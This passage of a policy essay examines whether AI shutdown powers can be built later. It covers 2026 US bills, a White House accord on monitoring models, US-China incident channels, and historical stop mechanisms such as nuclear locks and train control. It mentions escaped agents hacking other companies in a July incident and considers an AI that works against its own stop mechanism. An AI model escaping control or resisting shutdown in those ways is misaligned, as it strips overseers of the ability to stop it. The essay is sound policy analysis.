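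The order also has no expiry date. California's requirement to lift an order once the danger has passed is better, but officials would presumably decide when it had passed. An automatic expiry would be harder to abuse. For instance, an order could end after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, with a lawyer for the company present. In a real emergency, the government should be able to show a judge some evidence by then. The judge could hear secret evidence in private, and the government could publish the rest after the danger had passed.

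The size of the response could also depend on the strength of the evidence. One official might be able to suspend a single group of agents for a day, while closing a whole service might require a second department's agreement and a finding by technical experts independent of both. Lieu's bill requires the Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but not to get their consent. All three serve the same president, so even requiring consent would protect a company better against one official's mistake than against a president's grudge.

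Courts and technical experts can't do much about a power that the government never uses. A government may hesitate to use it because its own departments depend on the model, or because it fears helping a foreign rival. The law could make inaction harder to hide by requiring officials to record why they declined to act after a serious warning, and to show the record to a legislative committee.

Lawmakers could add such protections to a power they created in a hurry, but they often don't. In March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every American bank, relying on a doubtful interpretation of a law from the First World War. Three days later, Congress received and passed a bill that approved what he had done and gave him further powers. Most members of the House had not read it. Congress could probably authorise an AI shutdown just as fast if people were frightened enough, provided the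 system was on servers that somebody could find. So a legal power to stop AI could be created late, but it would probably have fewer safeguards and might be hard to take back.

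## Whether a stop button becomes politically easier or harder to get

A frightened Congress can legislate within days, as it did for the banks in 1933. Supporters of an early stop button doubt that they can rely on this, because they expect the votes to become harder to win as people depend on AI for more of their work, AI companies have more money to spend on politics, and stopping comes to look like surrendering to China. The opposite claim is that a stop button will become easier to get, since each incident persuades more people that they need one. The second half of 2026 provides some evidence on both claims.

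### A day without a major model

Past outages give some idea of what a stop would disrupt. On December 11, 2024, a faulty change took down ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services for more than four hours, partly because it locked engineers out of the controls they needed to reverse it. In June 2025, a partial outage lasted more than ten hours. Many users had to do the work themselves or try a competitor, but neither outage caused a wider emergency.

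Switching to a competitor works less well when many users do it at once. On June 4, 2024, Anthropic's Claude and the search service Perplexity went down on the same morning as ChatGPT, possibly because they could not handle the surge of users coming from ChatGPT.

An outage does more harm as more people use a model. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. The harm depends even more on what people use the model for. An outage would inconvenience someone who drafts emails with it, while a company that relies on it for customer service and programming could become unable to do much of that work.

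Suppose a model like that stopped working at nine on a Monday morning. Chat windows on shops' websites would return errors, and callers would queue for the few human staff. Other software that relies on the model would fail too, including products whose customers have never heard of it. AI agents would leave orders half processed, and staff would have to check which had gone through. By the afternoon, firms with a second supplier might be working again. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. His company sells security software, but the point is plausible, because a small firm can rarely afford to maintain versions of its systems for two suppliers.

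The damage is greater when the failing software is part of critical systems. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. A stop that switched off whole data centres might look more like the Amazon cloud failure of October 20, 2025. That failure lasted about 15 hours and disrupted British banks, the payment app Venmo and the messaging service Signal.

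Growing dependence on AI also means an official needs stronger evidence before ordering a stop. Suppose, for illustration, that a day's stop costs the economy $500 million and prevents $10 billion of damage if the alarm is genuine. An official who considers only these amounts should order the stop if the alarm has more than a 5% chance of being genuine. If dependence raises the cost to $5 billion, the chance has to be above 50%, and early evidence about a rogue system will often be too weak to establish that.

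Dependence on AI therefore makes a stop button harder to press, but it has much less effect on whether people can build one. A company can test its shutdown procedure on a few servers at a time without its customers noticing. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio expects clear rules on shutdown to increase AI adoption, because businesses invest more readily when they know what the law requires. If that is right, a law that creates a stop button will gradually make the button more expensive to use, because more businesses will depend on AI.

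### Money and influence

AI companies can now spend heavily on politics. OpenAI's revenue grew from about $3.7 billion in 2024 to about $13 billion in 2025. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future with more than $100 million. This group of political committees opposes strict AI regulation. But in February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

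The industry's size may protect it more than its donations do. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump regards AI as an engine of the stock market. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that after November's summit in China, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A long shutdown of a leading model could easily cut share values by that much. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12.

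Huang had resigned in a scandal over his relationship with a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry calls the accusation groundless. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to take Huang back, and that he returned 11 days after resigning. They also report that Huang lobbied for months before the administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A president who intervenes this much to protect one chip company would probably hesitate to switch off an AI company's main product.

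The scandal also shows the limits of this influence. The New York Times broke the story on October 29, and by early December congressional leaders had agreed that the annual defence package would include chip-tracking rules the industry had resisted.

### Five months after the July incident

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported on the first bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on July 21, and seven days after Hugging Face's own disclosure. The table shows how much followed.

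| Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | 2 | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| August 6 | 16 | Lieu calls for Congress to pass it this year, after incidents at Anthropic and Meta |
| September 15 | 56 | House members introduce the Stop Rogue AI Act, on standards for controlling agents |
| September 16 | 57 | Paul blocks Kennedy's bill in the Senate |
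| September 18 | 59 | Newsom orders officials to study a kill switch |
| September 24 | 65 | Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduces an AI Emergency Button Act in the House |
| September 29 | 70 | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| November 3 | 105 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| December 4 | 136 | Congress has still not passed a stop-button bill |

Congress was less responsive than the two days suggest. The sponsors already had a text before either disclosure, so the incident probably affected only when they introduced the bill. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, Rep. Ted Lieu argues that the continuing hacks make the bill more urgent, but it was still in committee in late November.

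Part of the delay had little to do with AI. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy said in September that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably also in the session after them. The House left for a seven-week campaign break the day after Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, according to the blog post *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026). *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a more general explanation from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If Warner is right, July's break-in did not frighten Congress enough to make it act.

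Another bill looked more promising at the time. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing an AI safety bill. Gold's sources considered it the only one with a chance before 2027. Thune, the Republican majority leader, could have brought it to a vote. But Cruz said the bill was about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, so it might have done nothing about an escaped agent even if it had passed.

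The chip rules moved much faster after October's scandal. The Chip Security Act had already cleared a House committee, and the defence package was about to come up for a vote. The scandal gave Congress a reason to finish something that was nearly ready. In July, no committee had worked on a stop-button bill, and there was no must-pass bill to attach one to. An incident seems to help most when lawmakers have already settled the details, which is a reason to draft a bill early even if nobody expects it to pass yet.

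### What voters think

The incidents may have made AI matter more in elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. However, the poll combined AI with data centres, and someone who voted against a data centre because of its electricity use may have no opinion on who should be able to shut down a model.

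In September, AP and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". People can think this and still object to losing a tool they use at work, so the result is weaker evidence of support for stopping AI than it is often taken to be. Public unease also predates the incidents. In April 2023, YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it. The two questions differ too much to show whether opinion has changed, and neither covered an emergency stop. Pollsters could usefully ask respondents whether officials should be able to close a service the respondents rely on, for how long, and on what evidence.

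If public support was already high in 2023, lack of support cannot explain why Congress had not acted by December 2026. More likely, voters did not care enough about the subject to make inaction politically risky. The election may have changed this, since candidates now have evidence that voters care.

### Calls to slow down and the case against them

In September, appeals also came from the industry. On September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support. Employees made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, told AP that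 he had never known an industry to ask for regulation in this way.

Slower AI development could make it more feasible to build a stop button later, because engineers and officials would have more time to prepare before companies reach a dangerous ability. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable began a campaign in early December modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, makes a similar argument for a complete halt. He thinks a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. But a halt would first need its own agreement and enforcement, so Congress would have to act quickly to gain that time.

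The companies have also given up little so far by making these requests. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote on September 9 that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. AP notes that it remains unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. They may welcome outside audits but still oppose a minister or secretary who wants to switch off their main product.

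Their opponents distrust these motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that suited it. This suspicion is reasonable for some rules. A company with thousands of employees can handle audits and licences more easily than a new competitor can, and an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could protect their position. The suspicion is less convincing for the duty in Lieu's bill, which does not apply to small companies.

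In June 2025, Huang objected to Amodei's warnings and argued that companies make AI safer by developing it openly, as medical researchers do. Open development does help outsiders find faults, but July's agents were already attacking other companies before outsiders knew there was anything to examine. Huang isn't neutral, because Nvidia earns more when companies train larger models, and Amodei has a financial interest through Anthropic, though this doesn't make either of them wrong.

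Trump's objection is broader. At the summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen on November 19, he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He believes whichever country wins in AI will win overall. On that view, even a brief halt is dangerous unless the other side halts too.

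### The White House accord

The administration's main response to the autumn's warnings was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump signed on September 29 with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Vance said at the signing that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

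The companies promised four layers of control. They would monitor their models during training and use, partly to keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an outside auditor would check it again, and a board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method.

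None of the four layers requires a company to be able to shut a model down, and none gives an official the authority to order a shutdown. A company could keep every promise in the accord and have no plan for switching off a model that its customers use. Better monitoring would still have helped in July.

The accord does not rule out stronger measures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that on October 4 Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in 120 days. That is around February 1, 2027, more than six months after OpenAI's disclosure. The report will cover AI's opportunities as well as its risks,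 so it may not discuss shutdown.

### Why China's conduct matters

If the United States stopped its companies from training new models and China did not, American companies would lose part of their lead and the danger from new models would remain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, and that any AI attack people see comes from Chinese models. July's attack contradicts that second claim, because the agents were OpenAI's.

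The argument from rivalry with China is much stronger against a halt than against a shutdown. Switching off one escaped agent gives China no advantage, and neither does a law requiring companies to be able to do so. But a shutdown that kept the best American model out of service for months would be a real concession. Opponents who cite China against every kind of stop button are treating a short emergency measure as if it were a decision to stop competing.

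Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September. Neither side explained which incidents would count or what it would tell the other. In November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange good practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

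After Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Xi also called for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

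None of this obliges either country to stop an AI system. The incident channel would let an American official tell Beijing that an escaped agent was running in a Chinese data centre, but China could ignore the message or take a week to investigate it. The military understanding is about who decides to start an operation, so it would not help anyone end one that an AI system had begun by mistake. Still, a working channel could save hours in an emergency, because officials would not have to find the right counterpart first.

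July's incident did not start these talks. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to open an official dialogue, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. On the day OpenAI made its disclosure, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for a meeting. The incident may have influenced the agenda, and perhaps the decision to include an incident channel, but the record does not establish either.

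The channel could also disappear. American and Chinese officials held an earlier dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The current channel depends heavily on two leaders who get on well while their officials fight over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. A worldwide halt would need much more trust than the current channel does, since each country would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

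### From votes to working equipment

The new Congress will be friendlier to a stop button. Lieu joins the House leadership in January, and Moran will help lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for giving the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

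Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. They would normally need four Republican senators to bring a bill to a final vote. Committee leaders also disagree about who should handle AI, and according to Lau and colleagues, some have lobbied against a special panel that would take the subject away from them.

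Passing a law is only the first step in building a stop button. If Congress passed Lieu's bill and Trump signed it by January 3, 2027, the government's rule would be due by April 3, 256 days after OpenAI's disclosure. For a company that already controls its servers, politics would account for most of that time, because OpenAI rebuilt its own response system in weeks. For controls built into chips, the hardware would account for most of the time, because it takes years however quickly Congress votes.

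The events of 2026 support the claim that incidents make politicians more willing to legislate. Within five months, members of both parties had introduced several bills, Newsom had reversed his position, and some of the companies that would have to comply were asking for regulation. The money and the rivalry with China slowed Congress down, but there is little sign that they made a stop button less likely than it was in June. Five months is a short period, though, and dependence on AI may take years to have its full effect. The next incident may also be too subtle to persuade anyone, or so severe that a law passed afterwards no longer helps.

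The other claim has better support when applied to using the button. Trump's remark about trillions of dollars suggests how a president might think when asked to close a popular service on uncertain evidence. On present evidence, a legal power to stop AI on companies' own servers is not politically impossible to get later, but it would come too late for an emergency that lasts days. It would also become more expensive to use each year as dependence on AI grows.

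Lawmakers could limit that expense by requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain and practise a way of working without any particular model. Such a rule would be easier to introduce soon, while these organisations still employ people who remember how to do the work themselves.

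## Stop mechanisms that other fields added late

Five months of AI politics is a short record from which to judge what people can build later. Other fields have a much longer one, because engineers and regulators have often added stop mechanisms to technologies that were already in wide use. The same four questions help to compare AI with five American cases:

- Could people reach the equipment?
- Did its owners cooperate?
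- Did society survive the first failure?
- Did the mechanism work when people needed it?

In three of the cases, people added the mechanism late. In the other two, a rule or a device already existed and failed anyway.

### Locks on nuclear weapons in Europe

By 1962 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, and allied troops would have fired some of them in a war. Officials in Washington worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed individual might fire one, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Neither had happened when they acted on this worry.

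On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy decided to put locks on every nuclear weapon that NATO commands held or would receive. These locks, now called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until somebody enters a code. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes advice from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who set out five options. The smallest covered the missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on alert, and would have taken about a year. Kennedy chose the largest, which was planned for completion in August 1964 at a cost of about $23.4 million, or roughly $250 million in today's money.

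That is 26 months for what Wiesner called a crash programme. He thought it was feasible because engineers had already developed usable locks. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work ahead of almost everything else.

Adding locks to weapons designed without them was awkward. Many weapons could take an electromechanical lock with a numerical code. On some bombs, technicians would have to cover the socket for the arming plug with a mechanical combination lock until engineers developed something better. Wiesner had no locking hardware for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for troops to use near the front. He recommended building better locks into future weapons. Locks could still be added late, but some of the older weapons ended up with worse ones, a drawback that the $23.4 million does not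 reflect.

The US government could reach its nuclear weapons to fit the locks because American officers kept custody of them, including those meant for allied forces. Kennedy had also stopped sending new ones until plans for the locks were under way, which kept the number that needed them from growing. There is no public record of anyone trying to fire one of these weapons without permission since then, so the locks have not faced a real test. Wiesner expected them to stop a disturbed individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops, but not to defeat an organised group or a foreign government that had seized a weapon.

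### Trading halts after the crash of 1987

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by almost 23%. Two groups appointed by President Reagan recommended that exchanges halt trading at the same time during such a fall. According to a document from the SEC Historical Society, the aim was to replace improvised halts, which can happen when buyers disappear, with orderly ones planned in advance.

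The exchanges needed about a year to get trading halts approved. They formally proposed the halts in July 1988, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, approved them in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Will Allow Trading Halts if Prices Plunge*. Trading would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, according to the Chicago Fed. The halts required agreement more than new equipment, because each exchange could already stop its own trading. Some in the industry objected that a halt would only make investors panic.

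The first use, nine years later, seemed to prove them right. On October 27, 1997, the Dow fell 350 points, by then the first trigger, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. When it resumed, prices fell to the next trigger, 550 points, within 24 minutes, and the markets closed for the day, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997*. The halt clearly did not calm traders, though prices might have fallen just as fast without it.

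The more basic problem was that the triggers were out of date. In 1988 the Dow stood at around 2,100, so a fall of 250 points was about 12%. By October 1997 the index was so much higher that a fall of 350 points was only 4.5%. The SEC later testified that it had not intended the halts for the kind of fall that happened that day. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reports that the new triggers were about 900, 1,800 and 2,700 points, or roughly 10%, 20% and 30% of the index at the time.

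The halts did better in March 2020, when they stopped trading four times as the pandemic spread. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and seemed to calm the markets without doing harm. The group included the exchanges that run the halts, so it had an interest in a favorable finding.

### Automatic train control

In 1970, after a train collision in Darien, Connecticut, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first recommended that regulators study automatic train control. The modern version, positive train control, slows or stops a train if its driver passes a red signal or goes too fast.

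Congress did not require positive train control until 2008. That September, a commuter train hit a freight train in Chatsworth, California, and 25 people died. Investigators believe the commuter train's driver missed a red signal while texting. A bill on train control was already before Congress, and the president signed the requirement into law 34 days after the crash, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018).

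Installing the equipment took 12 years. Congress moved the law's original deadline from December 2015 to 2018, with extensions to 2020 for railroads that met certain conditions. Railroads struggled to get radio frequencies in cities, test the many parts, and make the equipment on one company's trains work on another's tracks. In December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was running on all 57,536 miles of route that needed it.

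The owners cooperated slowly, partly because of the price. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated the cost at about $14 billion, nearly as much as the railroads' total capital spending in a year. In 2009 it had estimated that the system would bring $90 million a year in safety benefits and cost $850 million a year to maintain. Congress required the system even though, by that calculation, it would never pay for itself.

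People died before railroads finished installing train control. In 2015 an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight passengers. The NTSB found that train control would have prevented the derailment. Two more fatal crashes followed in December 2017 and February 2018, where railroads were still installing it.

The NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Multitrain Collision and Derailment* (2025) calls the finished system successful at enforcing signals, but describes a collision in Pennsylvania in March 2024 that it did not prevent. A freight train had permission to enter a section of track behind another train at up to 20 miles an hour, provided the driver could stop in time. He was going 13 miles an hour and could not. The system enforced the top speed but lacked the information to detect that he was about to hit a stationary train.

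### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and the rule was fully in force by August 2012.

In late July 2012, a technician at Knight Capital installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and on August 1 a new type of order triggered it. The program no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

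Knight's staff could reach the servers and had strong reason to shut them down. But the firm had no procedure for halting the program, so its technicians looked for the fault while the trading continued. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program there too. The market-wide halts did not help, because only a fall in the whole market triggers them.

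Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that it complied with the rule. In that review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The markets recovered quickly, but Knight's parent company merged with a competitor the year after the incident.

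### The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon

A blowout preventer is a stack of seals and blades on the seabed that can close an oil well in an emergency. The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had used the same one since 2001. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. The preventer did not seal the well, which leaked for 87 days.

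The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014) explains what probably went wrong. The crew's first attempt to stop the flow sealed the well for a short time, but it also created a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the drill pipe, which buckled the pipe and pushed it off-centre. As a last resort, an automatic emergency system then closed two blades that should have cut the pipe and sealed the well. Because the pipe was off-centre, the blades only punctured it.

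The emergency system also had two control units, in case one failed. Faulty wiring had drained a battery in one of them and left it useless. The other had a different wiring fault that should have disabled it too, but a second dead battery happened to cancel out the fault.

Tests could have found these problems. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) says that every week the rig's crew checked the parts needed for daily drilling, but that neither industry practice nor American rules required tests of the automatic emergency system. For most of the time the rig was drilling this well, the blades could not have reliably cut the pipe in use, even if it had been straight.

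BP, which was in charge of the well, said the Board's explanation rested on flawed assumptions about the emergency system, according to the Fort Worth Business Press' *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer*. The trade publication Hart Energy notes that a 2011 National Academy of Engineering report reached a different conclusion about why the blades did not cut the pipe. Whichever explanation is right, the companies had relied on an emergency system they did not test.

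### Does a stop button give false comfort?

One objection to a stop button is that people will take more risks because they believe they can always press it. The Deepwater Horizon accident provides some evidence for this. BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, both required two barriers against a blowout, and they counted the open blowout preventer as one because they assumed it would close. On the day of the accident, it was the only physical barrier left that could have contained the well. But they thought the well was safe mainly because they had misread tests of the cement at the bottom. The preventer may have made them less careful, but the rig would not have been safer without one.

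A similar objection applies to laws. Knight's managers believed they were complying with the SEC's rule, and a company that has filed its shutdown plan with the government may also wrongly believe it can shut down its models. This is a reason to require companies to demonstrate a shutdown as well as file a plan.

A backup does not make up for a lack of testing. Suppose a stop mechanism has two independent control units, each with a 2% chance of breaking in any given month. The chance that both are broken is at most 0.04% if engineers test them every month and repair any faults they find, but it rises to about 27% if nobody tests them for three years.

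Which part of a stop mechanism people test also matters. An AI company that pauses a training run every week has tested something like the rig's everyday equipment, but not whether its staff could stop a group of agents that had gained administrator access to the servers, or what the staff would do if the monitoring showed nothing wrong.

Tests have risks of their own. Knight ran a disaster recovery test one weekend in October 2011, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. That cost the firm almost $7.5 million. An AI company could limit such losses by testing a few servers first and checking afterwards that everything has returned to normal.

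Staff may also switch off a mechanism that gives them trouble. After a speeding train crashed in Spain in 2013, killing 79 people, investigators found that the railway had turned off train control on some locomotives because it was not working properly, according to the Congressional Research Service. Monitoring like OpenAI's uses a lot of compute, so a company short of chips might be tempted to switch it off too.

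### The sceptic's reading and the reply

The five cases give these answers to the four questions:

| Case | Could people reach the equipment? | Did the owners cooperate? | Did society survive the first failure? | Did the mechanism work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear locks | Yes | Yes, one government owned the weapons | No failure had occurred | No known real test |
| Trading halts | Yes | Yes, the exchanges proposed them | Yes | Poorly in 1997, better in 2020 |
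| Train control | Yes, but over 57,536 miles | Slowly, because the law required it | Yes | Yes, within its limits |
| Knight Capital | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, there was no procedure for a halt |
| Blowout preventer | Only remotely, nearly a mile underwater | In the emergency, but not in testing beforehand | Yes | No |

A sceptic could say that safety engineering normally works this way: people use a technology, find out how it fails and then add the right protection. Exchanges could hardly have chosen good triggers before seeing a modern crash, and even then they had to correct them ten years later. Railroads developed working versions of train control in the 1980s, but these were too expensive to install nationwide. On this view, Collingridge's dilemma usually causes inconvenience rather than disaster. Building early doesn't guarantee protection either, since both the SEC's rule and the blowout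 preventer were in place before the accidents they were meant to prevent.

The cases support much of this. They contradict the claim that a stop mechanism can never be built later, at least where people can find the equipment and its owners obey the law. They give little support to the claim that waiting makes one more expensive. In 2004, for example, the Federal Railroad Administration expected train control to become more affordable.

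But preventable accidents continued during the wait. The NTSB (2021) has investigated 154 accidents since 1969 that train control could have prevented. According to the magazine Trains, they killed 305 people, or about six a year, and injured 6,883. The magazine also quotes a former NTSB chairman as saying that it took a "tombstone mentality" to make Congress act. A country can withstand such losses for half a century while it waits for cheaper equipment, but this is weak evidence about whether waiting would be safe with a technology that might kill millions of people at once.

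The decision to install this equipment came late, but much of the preparation was already done. Kennedy could order locks on nuclear weapons because engineers had already developed them, and Congress could pass a law within weeks of the Chatsworth train collision because it already had a bill. This is a reason to design and test AI stop mechanisms now, even if nobody is ready to require them.

Small failures do not always lead people to prepare for large ones. After losing $7.5 million in 2011, Knight fixed the problem that had caused the loss but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders, and one of them did so ten months later.

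### How far AI resembles these cases

Adding a stop mechanism for a model on its developer's own servers resembles adding trading halts, because the company can reach the machines. OpenAI rebuilt its response system within weeks of July's breach. Adding controls inside AI chips is more like adding train control, because it requires new equipment in many places and a common standard among owners who would rather not pay for it. American railroads took 12 years to install train control even though Congress had authority over all of them, and the owners of AI chips are subject to many different governments.

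None of the five cases involved anything like published weights, which anyone can download and copy. The bombs and locomotives were physical objects that officials could count. A better comparison might be the cane toad, which Australians released in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles. The toads multiplied, and Australia has never eradicated them.

AI also changes faster. The fixed thresholds for trading halts went out of date because the Dow roughly quadrupled in a decade. At its recent growth rate, the world's AI compute quadruples in about a year and a half, so lawmakers would have to revise a fixed threshold in a shutdown law much more often.

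None of the machines in these cases resisted being stopped. The drill pipe buckled under physical forces, and Knight's program did not hide its trades or try to keep technicians away from the servers. Only the designers of the nuclear locks had to plan for an intelligent opponent, and Wiesner admitted that his locks could not fully protect a weapon from an organised group that had seized it. An AI system that understands its stop mechanism and has time to work on it could be a similar opponent, so these cases provide little reassurance about AI that resists.

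The most important difference may be that people might not get a second attempt with AI. After the 1987 crash and after Chatsworth, people could investigate and build something better. July's breach was recoverable too, and the railways are a reasonable guide for anyone who expects the next few AI failures to be of that size. For someone who thinks the first serious failure could be impossible to recover from, the nuclear locks are a better guide, because Kennedy ordered them before anyone had fired a weapon without permission.
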